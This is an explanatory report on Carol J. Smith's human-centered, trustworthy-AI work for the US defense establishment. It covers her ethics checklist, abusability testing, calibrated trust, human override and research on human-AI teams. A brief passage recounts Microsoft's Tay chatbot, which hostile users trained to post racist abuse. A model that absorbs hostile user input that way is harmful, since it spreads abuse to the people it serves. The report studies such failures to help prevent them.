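# Carol J. Smith on Human-Centered and Trustworthy AI for Defense

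## Who is Carol J. Smith, and how did she come to work on AI for defense?

Carol J. Smith is a user-experience (UX) researcher, which means she studies how people understand and use a product and how it affects them. She leads the Trust Lab in the AI Division of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense. Her main claim is that a team building an AI system should start from the people who will use it and the people it will affect, and that a person must always be accountable for decisions about someone's life, health or reputation. Much of her work aims to make military AI usable for soldiers, many of whom have no background in computer science.

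### From usability studies to the Pentagon's research center

Smith began her career in 2001 and holds a master's degree in human-computer interaction from DePaul University, according to the IA Conference's *Carol J. Smith*, a speaker biography. For years she did ordinary usability work. UXPA's *Carol Smith*, a 2019 biography from the User Experience Professionals Association, mentions studies with children, doctors and people with disabilities. In an early job that resembled her later work, she studied how operators of huge mining vehicles managed their machines and understood what was going on. The job was at the tire maker Goodyear, and the vehicles had tires 15 feet high and seated their operators about 30 feet up. She described this work, without dating it, in O'Neill's *What Can Carol Smith’s Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us* (2020), a podcast interview that is the fullest source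 for her career path, though it is her own account.

Smith began working on AI in 2015, according to a profile on the website of ICSE, a software engineering conference. The Society for Technical Communication's page *Carol Smith*, which includes a December 2015 event, lists her as manager of a design team in Pittsburgh for Watson, IBM's AI business.

In 2017 she joined Uber's self-driving car unit. She told O'Neill that she had been "somewhat ignorant" about the state of the technology. The cars in her neighborhood seemed to be driving themselves, and she hoped her children would ride in them instead of learning to drive. By 2020 she had given up that hope. At Uber she worked on the needs of three groups. Future passengers needed a reason to trust the car, the operators on board needed to know what it would do next, and the developers needed system data they could take in quickly without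 losing its meaning.

Smith moved from Uber to the SEI between 2019, when the UXPA biography lists her at Uber, and March 2020, by which time she was writing for the SEI's blog. She described the move to O'Neill as a chance to help keep "our warfighters" safe. She also said that ethics had been part of her work throughout her career, beginning with a researcher's duty to tell participants what a study is for and to let them stop. Conference pages suggest that she took up her present post around 2023 or 2024. UXLx's *Carol Smith*, from 2023, lists her as a senior research scientist, and the 2024 UXPA Boston program lists her as Trust Lab lead and principal research scientist. The IA Conference biography gives the newer title and mentions ten years of work on AI, which she began in 2015, so it dates from 2025 or later. She is also an adjunct instructor at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction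 Institute.

### What the SEI is

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). According to the Software Engineering Institute's *About the SEI*, FFRDCs are nonprofit, public–private partnerships that do research for the US government, and the Department of Defense sponsors only ten of them. The institute started in 1984 with 15 staff and now has more than 600, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Government, CMU and SEI Leaders Celebrate 40 Years of Advancing Software*. In June 2025 the department renewed the university's contract to run the institute for another five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* values a five-year contract to operate the center at $1.5 billion.

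Such a center is meant to give the government technical advice from people with nothing to sell. In *Work with Us*, the Software Engineering Institute describes its own research as "objective and independent" and free from conflict of interest, but the Pentagon pays for the work. Smith's slides name the defense contract that funded them and include a notice that the views in them are not an official government position.

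The setting also explains why she works mostly on early prototypes. An FFRDC comes in when a problem is still open, and she told O'Neill that her work there is "super early", a matter of thinking through ideas. She therefore avoids the schedule pressure that most of her audience faces. When O'Neill asked whether teams feel that this kind of work slows them down, she said that her present job has no such constraint, but that she had met it in Agile teams, which release software in short cycles. If a release takes three weeks instead of two because the team stopped to protect people, she said, "I think that's a win." Those numbers are an illustration, and she did not offer a measurement of how much time the extra care takes.

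### Human-machine teaming and the Pentagon's principles

Her specialty is human-machine teaming, in which people and machines work interdependently on a shared task, each acting on what the other does. The operator on board the self-driving car, for example, has to follow what the car is doing to know when to step in. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes teaming as a relationship in which the human, the machine and their interactions all shape trust. Smith's version is more practical. In *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, a talk to a government audience, Smith (2022) borrowed a test from the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, based on how observable the machine's behavior is and how easily a person can direct it, even (or especially) when the situation is busy and new.

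On the defense side, the reference point is a set of five AI ethical principles. The Pentagon adopted them on February 24, 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had spent 15 months consulting experts and the public. They cover combat and non-combat uses alike. In the wording of the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, slightly shortened, they are:

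- **Responsible.** Personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant personnel understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
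- **Reliable.** Each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
- **Governable.** The department designs AI to do its intended job, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

Principles this general leave nearly everything open. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) mentioned systems that scan aerial images for targets, but the principles don't specify what such a system should show the analyst. Smith saw it as her job to work out such details. "How do you implement that for a soldier?" she asked in the O'Neill interview. The same question led to her later contribution to the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines.

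The politics around the principles have since changed. In January 2026 the department, now calling itself the Department of War (2026), issued a new AI strategy built around speed. Defense One (2026) reported that a section on "responsible AI" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and criticizes diversity, equity and inclusion, which Smith's 2022 slides list among the values a system should respect. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of putting the principles into effect, and recommends that the department's AI office define responsibilities and address staffing needs. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) cites officials who say that AI projects do not always adhere closely to the department's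 own guidelines.

### What she asks of designers

Smith gives her clearest advice to her own profession in *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, an invited essay she wrote around 2019 for the UXPA's journal, now the *Journal of User Experience*. She was one of the journal's editors at the time. She argues from experience and reports no original study. She assumes that a team already has a particular person with a particular problem in mind, and has checked that AI is a sensible answer. Her standard is that the system should be at least as accurate as a colleague doing the same task, and less biased. She argues that UX people should take responsibility at three decision points, none of which involves the screen.

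She starts with content and curation, meaning the choice and preparation of data. Designers should ask where the data came from, whether the intended audience will recognize its authors as reliable, whether those authors have varied enough backgrounds, and what is missing. She then asks the question she cares about most, "All data is biased—how is this data biased?" Her example is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which Reuters reported on in 2018. The system had learned to prefer men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon eventually dropped the project.

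This view of bias runs through all her talks. A few years later, in *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, Smith (2022) told her audience that "to be biased, is to be human", that complete objectivity is misleading, and that some bias is useful. The aim is then to reduce unintended or harmful bias, which is close to the Pentagon's wording under "equitable". This narrower aim is needed because, if every system is biased, a team cannot tell from that word alone what to fix. Even so, the essay's standard remains difficult to reconcile with her other remarks. Smith wants systems less biased than colleagues, yet she told O'Neill that it is "nonsense" to expect AI to remove the bias already present in, say, mortgage lending. These positions are compatible only if people find the bias in the data and act on it. In the same interview, she described a team that had done something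 similar. It knew its system was unfair to certain candidates, so it made decisions about them without the system, although that was slower.

Smith's second point is about training. She expects designers to ask what a good model would mean for the people who will use it, whether the subject experts can tell if it is accurate enough, and how they would know. She doesn't expect designers to choose the algorithm. She complains that teams often pick the algorithm first and look for data afterwards. Her example is a system that tells breakfast cereals apart. Building it takes weeks or months, and in that time a manufacturer may rebrand a box or change a recipe, so part of the system is already wrong when it is finished.

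Smith thinks UX has the most to offer on the last point, maintenance, where teams put in the least effort. It involves asking how the system might hurt someone, who would notice a problem and whom they would tell, how people can turn the system off safely, and who loses a service when they do. The label is a little misleading, since she wants the team to go through the worst cases before it starts work, but she does say that all three points continue for as long as the system exists. Her example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Hostile users trained it to post racist abuse, and Smith blames the team for having no plan for that. She adds that a more diverse team might have seen it coming, though this is a guess, and she admits that little is known about who was on the team.

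Parts of Smith's essay are out of date. She wrote that AI systems "can only learn a very narrow topic area" and could not hold even the knowledge of a pre-school education, neither of which is still true. Defense One reported that the January 2026 strategy includes a project to give department personnel Grok and Google's Gemini, general-purpose models that deal with almost any subject. The military uses GAO examined included agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Ready-made models also complicate her first decision point, because a team that adopts Gemini has not curated the training data and can't inspect it. Her questions about provenance are still good, but only the vendor can answer many of them.

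### How the message changed

Smith has given more than 250 talks, according to the IA Conference, and she reuses material heavily. Her two talks from 2022 share many slides, including the four themes of her framework and the engineer Grady Booch's demand that humans be able to "unplug the machines". They differ mostly in audience and examples. In January, she used the language of UX research and discussed SmartPackage, an invented consumer product that tracks online orders and photographs deliveries. She asked who can see the pictures and who decides when to send an alert. For the government audience later that year, she used the examples of a semi-autonomous car encountering an obstruction and a system that supports medical treatment decisions. She also added a list of things humans are "(still)" better at, such as judgment and socio-political nuance, and a plan for long-term oversight that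 includes watching for changes in the data a system receives.

In the essay, transparency was meant to "engender trust and increase engagement", and the January slides also give trust as the goal. The later talk changes the goal to "calibrated trust", meaning confidence that matches what the system can do. This small edit matters more than the new examples because an audience that took the earlier wording at face value could have concluded that more trust is always better.

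By February 2024, when UX Podcast released *Building trust in AI*, an interview with Smith, too much trust had become the main worry. Her essay had complained about how little such systems could cover, but ChatGPT had since arrived, and her complaint was now almost the reverse. These systems wrote fluently about everything, including facts they had invented, and companies were releasing them "without proper testing". Her advice to designers had changed much less. She told them to ask who the users are and what the obvious risks are, prevent the harms they can, and plan for the rest, including how to shut the system off and whom to tell.

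## What do her framework and checklist ask an AI team to do?

Smith set out her framework in a 2019 paper, *Designing Trustworthy AI*. People in the field often discussed ethics and trust, but she saw few frameworks that a team could follow while building a system. She based hers on a review of existing codes of ethics and on good practice in human–computer interaction and software development, and did not test it in an experiment. The SEI published a companion document, "Designing Ethical AI Experiences: Checklist and Agreement", which turns the framework into statements that a team discusses and agrees to. In her January 2022 workshop, Smith described the checklist as a bridge between "do no harm" and reality.

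The method starts with the team, whose members adopt a shared code of ethics, work through four themes, and complete the checklist together. SEI Podcasts (2020) presented the framework as a way to make AI trustworthy and useful to warfighters, though Smith's most detailed examples are set in the home.

### A varied team and a shared code

Smith wants teams with varied life experiences as well as varied skills. According to a line that O'Neill attributed to the checklist, people "with a variety of life experiences" will build better systems for "our diverse warfighters". O'Neill, a former touring musician, asked what his years in a van could contribute. Smith replied that soldiers also ride in cramped vehicles full of equipment they have to look after. The comparison is friendly but weak, since a team could learn the same thing by talking to soldiers.

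Her other example is much stronger. Someone who has been in a violent relationship or had a stalker will think of ways to abuse a product that would never occur to someone who has always felt safe. That knowledge is hard to get from a requirements document, and the team learns it only if that colleague is willing to bring it up. Smith makes leaders responsible for creating the "psychological safety" that allows this. Her slides cite a *Harvard Business Review* article that credits diverse teams with handling facts more carefully and being more innovative. The article is about teams in general, so it doesn't show whether a diverse AI team foresees more harms.

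Smith's example of a shared code is the Montréal Declaration, a set of ten principles from the Université de Montréal: well-being, autonomy, privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. A defense team already has the Pentagon's five principles. Smith thinks a written code helps people from different cultures find common ground and gives them explicit permission to raise awkward questions when the industry is pushing them to hurry.

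She doesn't expect the code to have much effect on its own. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) cites Thilo Hagendorff's finding that AI ethics codes lack technical detail and enforcement, and barely influence individual developers. The paper concludes that a team also needs targeted guidance, tools and processes. Smith's themes supply some of the missing detail, but they provide little enforcement beyond the team's own agreement.

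### The four themes

*Accountable to humans* includes Smith's rule that a person must answer for serious decisions, and requires that people can monitor the system and control its risks. Smith adds that when the system itself makes a significant decision, people must be able to get an explanation, override it, appeal it and reverse it. The team must also specify which jobs the system does and which a person does. For SmartPackage, the invented delivery tracker from her workshop, the team has to decide whether the system or the customer adds a new vendor. A bank can reopen a rejected loan application, but nobody can take back a shot or a photograph that has already spread. When a decision can't be reversed, the reversal requirement can only be a reason not to let the system make it.

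Under *cognizant of speculative risks and benefits*, the team lists its system's good uses, malicious uses, and unwanted consequences. It also needs a plan for the harms it can't prevent, starting with who can report a problem and to whom. O'Neill thought it was odd to apply this theme to offensive weapons. Smith replied that ideally people will always make the final decisions, and that no soldier wants to be responsible for killing someone they did not intend to injure. Her answer narrows the theme considerably, because harm to a weapon's intended target is no longer among the risks the team is trying to prevent.

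*Respectful and secure* largely asks the team to collect only the data it needs and take responsibility for keeping it safe. Smith asks of the delivery photographs and addresses that SmartPackage holds, "How is that information used?" She also wants security that ordinary people can manage, because a user who can't cope with the login will write the password on a sticky note. The theme also covers fairness, accessibility and inclusion, and it requires the system to be robust, valid and reliable, which her slides cover in one line although it could take years of engineering work.

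The remaining theme, *honest and usable*, requires an AI system to identify itself as one. Users should also learn who built it, where the data came from, what its limits are and why they might doubt it. A team should be able to say when a person would do better not to use the system at all. Smith tells teams to "overcommunicate" about problems, but this is difficult to reconcile with another example she gave O'Neill, the Bloomberg Terminal, a screen crammed with financial data that looks like a mess to an outsider but is very useful to an analyst. A technician repairing a system also needs different information from the person using it. If people's needs differ in this way, a team can't be honest simply by showing everyone everything, and it has to study each group of users to find out what they can take in.

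Some of these requirements are easy to check. A chatbot either tells people that it is an AI or it doesn't. Others, such as respect for equity, leave two careful teams free to reach opposite answers. Smith treats the checklist mainly as a way to start conversations, and her workshop adds questions that no one could answer with a tick. Who could be hurt? What lines won't the system cross? How does the system shift power? (She takes the last of these from the researcher Pratyusha Kalluri.)

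The amount of work depends on the system. O'Neill asked whether a team could check first for an ethical problem and carry on if it found none. Smith called this reasonable, as long as the first check is close to exhaustive. A tool that handles internal paperwork may need little beyond good, secure software, while one that deals with the public, personal data or an area with a history of discrimination needs much more. A click-through mock-up can probably skip this work, but Smith said a team that knows it is building an AI system must start when the project begins, because some early decisions are hard to undo later. She compared this to accessibility, which teams also like to postpone and then find they can't properly add.

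### Abusability testing, with a thermostat

The main exercise for the second theme is abusability testing, a workshop in which the team imagines how someone could misuse its system and whom that would hurt. Smith, who did not invent the exercise, credits the designer Dan Brown with making it popular. Web Directions' *Black Mirror Brainstorms* also credits Brown, and likens the exercise to penetration testing, where security specialists attack a system to find its flaws. Soltani (2019), in *Abusability Testing*, used the term for a conference talk in January of that year. The comparison with penetration testing is useful but limited, because a penetration tester finds out whether an attack on a real system works, whereas a workshop can only turn up misuses that its participants can imagine. This is a large part of why Smith cares who is on the team.

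In her version, the team lists a technology's benefits, then its vulnerabilities, and then writes an abuse scenario. Her example of smart thermostats and speakers fits these steps. The benefit is that a couple can control their home's temperature and sound from anywhere. The vulnerability is that people in close relationships share passwords. In the abuse scenario, the relationship turns violent and the violent partner moves out but still has access. That person can make life unbearable for whoever still lives there by making the house too hot or too cold and turning the speakers up and down. The partner doesn't need to hack anything, and the thermostat works as its makers intended when it responds to someone with a valid password, so an ordinary security test might find nothing wrong.

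Smith did not name a fix in the interview. For mitigation, her workshop slides include her usual questions about reporting a problem and shutting the system off. Applied to the thermostat, these questions suggest that the resident needs to be able to see who has access and remove them, even if the former partner opened the account. The company needs support staff who know what to do when the resident calls. If the resident switches off remote control, the heating still has to work from a dial on the wall. The fix also needs an abusability test, because a button that lets the person at home lock everyone else out would protect this victim, but an abuser who stayed in the house could use it against a partner who had fled.

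After the abuse scenario, the team writes a "Black Mirror" episode, named after the British television series about technology gone wrong. Smith credits this step to Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics. Smith's own episode is about SmartPackage, which was designed for individual users. In a household where several people order things, it starts refusing the others' deliveries and reports them to the shipping companies as errors. Nobody in the story means any harm, so a team that looked only for attackers would have missed the problem. Smith also gives teams prompts to get them started, such as a power cut, a lost signal or the statement "You've been hacked."

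Other versions of the workshop put more emphasis on prevention. In Women Talk Design's *abusability testing workshop*, participants draw a storyboard of the abuse and then brainstorm ways to prevent it. That seems a sensible addition, since a team could easily spend the whole session imagining abuse and leave with no changes to the product.

### Why she sets the trolley problem aside

Smith told O'Neill that most of her work is nothing like the trolley problem, which people often use to begin discussions of machine ethics. In that problem, someone must choose in the moment between two tracks, and people will die on either one. A design team starts work long before any accident and can change the situation itself. It can ask how to prevent the accident, where the trolley should stop, and whom to notify when it does.

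This describes the job well, but some trade-offs remain. Smith's example is an automatic stop for a military vehicle whose driver has lost control. The stop might prevent a crash, but she asks what new risk it brings. A vehicle that halts in the wrong place could leave soldiers exposed. Somebody still has to choose when the stop should trigger, and any choice may leave some people worse off. The team's advantage is that it has time to look for a third option and ask the people concerned.

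Her other example is a self-driving car that could pass another vehicle with a centimeter to spare and classify that as safe while its passengers were terrified. People also differ in how much room they want, which a puzzle about how many people die doesn't address. She asks whether one system can suit both an aggressive person and a careful one, or whether the team needs to build two.

### Does a checklist change what teams build?

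Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), who work on AI assurance at Carnegie Mellon, distinguish between usability and effectiveness. An approach is usable if its target users find it easy to use, and effective if someone can establish a causal link between using it and its intended result, such as diagnosing problems with an AI system. No one appears to have published an evaluation of the usability or effectiveness of Smith's checklist. A study of its effectiveness would have to compare what teams built using the checklist with what similar teams built without it.

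The closest evidence on usability concerns a different checklist. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners over repeated rounds to design a checklist for AI fairness. They were concerned that people may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit their needs. They found that a checklist could turn ad hoc efforts into a formal process and give more influence to people already pushing for fairness, though much would depend on the organization's culture. The study shows what practitioners thought would help them, but it did not measure whether their systems became fairer. Smith started from codes and good practice rather than from practitioners' input.

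Martelaro and colleagues point out that the fairness checklist calls for teams to envision possible harms early on but includes no method for doing so. Teams could use Smith's abusability testing for this step.

A checklist meant to cover every case can also be too general to use in any of them. For this reason, Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners might adapt a fairness checklist to their own work. Smith's checklist uses the same four themes for a delivery app and a military vehicle, so this problem is quite relevant to it. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) notes, based on earlier research, that people may misuse or ignore tools that don't fit their workflow and their organization's incentives.

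The "Black Mirror" step has somewhat better support. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports a user study in which people discussed stories about healthcare AI with AI agents. The stories helped them explore risks and benefits more creatively and think more broadly about ethical issues. The work builds on research that Fiesler co-wrote, so it comes from the same tradition as Smith's exercise. The study did not follow a product team to see whether it would act on what it imagined.

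Smith helped collect some of the most discouraging evidence. For the 2022 paper, she and her co-authors interviewed eight people about hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could fail and cause harm. Four worked in industry, three were consultants to industry and one taught software engineering for AI. The researchers had approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and had expected more to accept. They suspected that the subject was too sensitive, since talking about known risks can create liability. Because there were only eight volunteers, who were probably keener on safety than most, the findings point to problems worth investigating but can't reliably show how common each one is.

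All eight participants thought it important to consider risks, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked. Teams outside regulated industries often had no incentive to do this work. One participant said that colleagues left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", the kind of exclusion Smith's varied team is supposed to prevent. A consultant complained that some organizations analyze hazards mainly to placate newer staff. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets, which they had to update by hand and could not easily link to a changing system. One company did better, paying a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later happened.

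These interviews bear on the complaint that ethics work slows projects down. Smith thinks the time of "move fast and break things" is over, and she accepts some delay to protect people. Her point about early decisions supports this, because a week of work at the start may prevent the need for a redesign that is no longer possible later. But one of the eight interviewees had tried a new hazard-analysis method at a company that appreciated the thinking behind it and still found it too complicated for its schedule. Another said that the work never ends, since the team has to begin again as soon as it finishes a review. A team that completes Smith's checklist only once, at the beginning, avoids that repeated work but lets its answers go out of date.

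Martelaro and colleagues therefore planned lighter tools that would fit into modern software development, and mentioned card games as a way to get more people talking. They intended to survey practitioners, build and test prototypes, and then try them with working teams over a longer period. The 2022 paper covers only the literature review and the interviews.

Smith admitted to O'Neill that businesses are a "hard sell", and predicted that many people would not see why this work matters until there were lawsuits. Her later interviews suggest that lawsuits could also discourage the work. Some organizations had been discouraged from looking for hazards, because a company that has written down a danger can't easily claim it didn't know.

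## How much should people trust an AI system, and what should they control?

Even if a team finds most of its system's hazards, people may still rely on the system too much or leave it switched off. Smith begins her answer to this problem by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. In *Letting Go of the Numbers* (2024), her keynote to a pattern-recognition conference, she treats trust as a state of a person that is "complex, transient, and personal" and hard to measure. Teams can measure trustworthiness, which is a property of a system. She uses a definition from a 2023 work by Gardner and colleagues, in which a trustworthy system gives evidence that it is dependable in its context of use, and its users know what it can do while they are using it.

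### Trust that matches the system

Three years before the keynote, Smith's *Navigating the Complexity of Trust* (2021) defined trust as confidence in a good outcome that leads someone to hand over control of something important. It changes after particular events, such as a mistake, and can also fade for lack of new evidence. One slide reads, "Is 100% Trust the Goal?", and the rest of the talk implies that it is not.

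Her slides place trust on a scale, for which she draws on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper "Trust in Automation". Overtrust is confidence above what the system can do, and may lead to misuse. Distrust is confidence below it, and may lead to disuse. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. (The SEI has a center with the phrase in its name, the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation.)

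Gardner and colleagues define calibrated trust a little differently, as confidence in line with users' *perceptions* of a system's trustworthiness at the time. By that definition, people with a mistaken impression of a system could have calibrated trust and still trust it too much. Smith addresses this problem by adding that calibrated trust is a "true understanding" of the system's capabilities and limits. Testers need that addition because it gives them something besides the user's impression to compare the trust with.

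Overtrust can also turn into distrust. Smith imagines a colleague, Robin, who has had good results from generative AI in other work and so uses it to retrieve exact wording. It does this badly, and Robin may then avoid it even for tasks where it would help.

Trust can go wrong even when the user does nothing differently. Suppose a detector identifies military vehicles on a road, and is right on 95 of every 100 calls in clear weather but on only 70 in fog. Its operator checks 20 of every 100 calls at random, corrects any mistakes she finds, and accepts the other 80. She therefore accepts 80 × 0.05 = 4 wrong calls in clear weather and 80 × 0.30 = 24 in fog. She would have to check about 87 of every 100 calls in fog to bring that back down to 4. An operator who learned the job in fog might keep checking 87 calls on clear days, when nearly all of them are right.

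If one call in ten comes in fog, the detector's overall accuracy is 92.5%, a figure that is wrong for both kinds of weather.

### Letting go of some of the numbers

Smith's keynote is about the limits of performance measures such as accuracy. She accepts that teams need accuracy scores, along with precision (the share of a system's alarms that are correct), recall (the share of real cases it finds), and tests of speed and security. But she objects to stopping there, because teams learn "not much" from an accuracy score about whether a system fits its users' needs. Her slides illustrate this with an overnight flight from the US to Rome that landed more than 20 minutes early and burned less fuel, but served passengers their meal late and left them with less sleep.

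She adds five measures: fairness, likelihood of failure, explainability, usability and usage. The slides credit SEI colleagues with leading the research on the first three. The slides don't give a formula or passing score for any of the five, so a team has to work out most of the method itself.

Anusha Sinha leads the fairness research. In one of its examples, an image classifier correctly labels photographs "balance beam" but for the wrong reasons, and then gives a horizontal bar the same label. In a high-stakes example, a system has data placing Carol in town during a protest and predicts that she organized it. A team could test the system on images without the misleading cue. It could also compare error rates between groups of people, but it would need to know who belongs to each group. Smith warns that deleting obvious indicators such as gender or zip code makes bias harder to track,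 while less visible indicators stay in the data.

The discussion of likelihood of failure draws on Eric Heim's work on uncertainty. If a system reports low confidence in an answer, its user can turn to another sensor or alert an analyst. A team can test whether the reported confidence is accurate by collecting all the answers with 90% confidence and checking whether about 90% were right. The slides list things that can make the test result unreliable after deployment, including a failing sensor, a change of context and kinds of object missing from the training data. A detector that passed in clear weather would therefore need testing again in fog.

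Smith warned in 2021 that "Transparency isn't clarity." Violet Turri, of Smith's lab, leads the work on explainability. One possible test of an explanation is whether people who see it reject more of the system's wrong answers. Asking them whether they found it helpful is easier but could mislead. *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for defense testers (Razin and Alexander, 2024), cites research suggesting that signs of transparency can raise users' trust even when the transparency isn't real.

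Usability and usage are closest to her own training. For usability, a team watches people work with a prototype, ranks the problems, fixes them and tests again. Usage data comes from the system's logs and is easy to count but hard to interpret. Steady use of the detector in fog would be a bad sign, and people who avoid a poor system may be showing good judgment, so someone has to ask users for their reasons. A 2023 podcast on measuring trustworthiness, which Smith recorded with the design researchers Katherine-Marie Robinson and Alex Steiner, also covered expectations. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) said organizations must manage these if they want appropriate trust.

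Smith wants to keep numerical measures and add what users can explain, so her keynote is less radical than its title. Usage is a count, likelihood of failure is a probability, and most fairness tests compare rates.

### Does trustworthiness belong to the system?

Myke Cohen, who studies human–AI systems, argues in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that trustworthiness belongs to the people and the AI together, because decisions now come from a chain of human and AI inputs. He says testers should therefore evaluate the interaction. His best example is a system that reports it is "90% confident". An airport security officer may find that too low to let a bag through, while a clinician sorting patients may find it implausibly high for a diagnosis.

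The fog example supports Cohen's view. With the same detector in the same fog, the operator accepts 24 wrong calls or 4, depending on how many she checks. Smith's definition partly agrees with him, since it requires users to know what the system can do, which is a fact about the users. But a separate word for the system is useful in practice, because a buyer can return a detector that fails in fog, whereas a bad result from a human–AI pair leaves it unclear who has to fix what. Cohen's approach also takes a lot of resources. He says that realistic experiments with people lag far behind new models, and he would save these experiments for advances likely to change how people and AI decide together.

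### Who makes the final decision

Smith's position on control has hardly changed since she wrote in *Designing Trustworthy AI* (Smith, 2019) that people must stay "safe and in control". One of her rules is that a person must answer for serious decisions about anyone's life, quality of life, health or reputation. A second rule, from her framework, is that significant decisions the system itself makes must be explained, and people must be able to override, appeal and reverse them.

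The two rules overlap. Refusing someone a mortgage surely affects their quality of life, so it is unclear whether a system may refuse it and allow an appeal, or whether a person must decide first. "Responsible" is also a weaker word than "decides", because a manager can be responsible for ten thousand automated refusals without having read any of them.

She also wants people to be able to stop the system. Smith's 2022 slides borrow a rule from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who analyzed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The rule is that actions that lead to a safe state should be easy, and actions that can lead to an unsafe one should be hard. Smith and O'Neill illustrated the point with the children's film *Cloudy With a Chance of Meatballs*, in which a machine pelts people with food and can't be turned off.

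O'Neill asked how this fits warfighting, and whether an enemy would ignore any code of ethics and tempt the United States to automate more and more. Smith replied that the country has long faced opponents who will do anything to win, and "that's just not the way we do the work that we do". She said individual soldiers make the decisions that are left to them and carry the responsibility, as they always have, because an AI system "doesn't have rights and responsibilities. It's just a computer." She admitted that soldiers don't always follow the armed forces' standards.

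This settles who is to blame, but a soldier can be blamed without being able to judge the machine's advice. Cohen points out that users have less and less control over how AI-assisted decisions are made, yet remain responsible for the outcomes. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, cites research showing that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking.

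According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover systems that analyze intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. A person still formally decides in those cases, so an organization could nominally satisfy Smith's rule even if the software largely determined the decision.

### Do soldiers trust AI too much?

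The usual worry is automation bias, which Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, define as a tendency to favor information from automated systems over other sources. Razin and Alexander describe a deadly case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot missile defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had the override Smith asks for, and the time and ability to see that the tracks weren't missiles, but they didn't stop the engagement because their training had taught them to trust the system. Testing had involved hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, while the war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights. Other factors also contributed.

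Recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that military personnel trust AI too readily. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on the machine, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. In a separate study reported by Defense One (2026), West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to make an automation-bias error.

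None of these participants were making decisions about real people. Reluctance to use a system also isn't necessarily a mistake, and whether it counts as distrust in Smith's sense depends on how good the system's advice was. The Israeli study found that explanations reduced the aversion, but that is an improvement only if the advice deserved more trust. Still, the results suggest that Smith was right to keep distrust on her scale, even though public concern, and much of her own by 2024, was about overtrust.

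Speed makes it harder for people to calibrate their trust in an AI system. The researchers quoted by Defense One think decision aids shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, which could lead officers to delegate the decision. The operator in the fog needs to make more than four times as many checks as before, and a commander may want her to work faster. Christianson and colleagues recommend monitoring the operators as well as the AI, and introducing new systems gradually through training. But the 2003 Patriot crews had time to spare, so slowing down would not be enough without also training people to doubt the system.

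### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This conflicts with Smith's idea of teaming, which assumes that people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) repeats an example from the 2024 paper, in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People did much better with the AI's help, but the AI alone got four more answers right in every hundred than the two together. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did better at creating content, and at tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

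Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 people recruited online against GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind the best of late 2026. The AI alone scored 68.9%. A method that chose between the human and AI answers according to their confidence scored 69.3%. There was little to gain, because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's reported confidence was also similar whether its answers were right or wrong, which makes it a poor guide to when the AI is likely to fail. On the questions where the AI was least sure, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. That gain came mostly from adopting correct suggestions, and people rarely caught the AI's errors.

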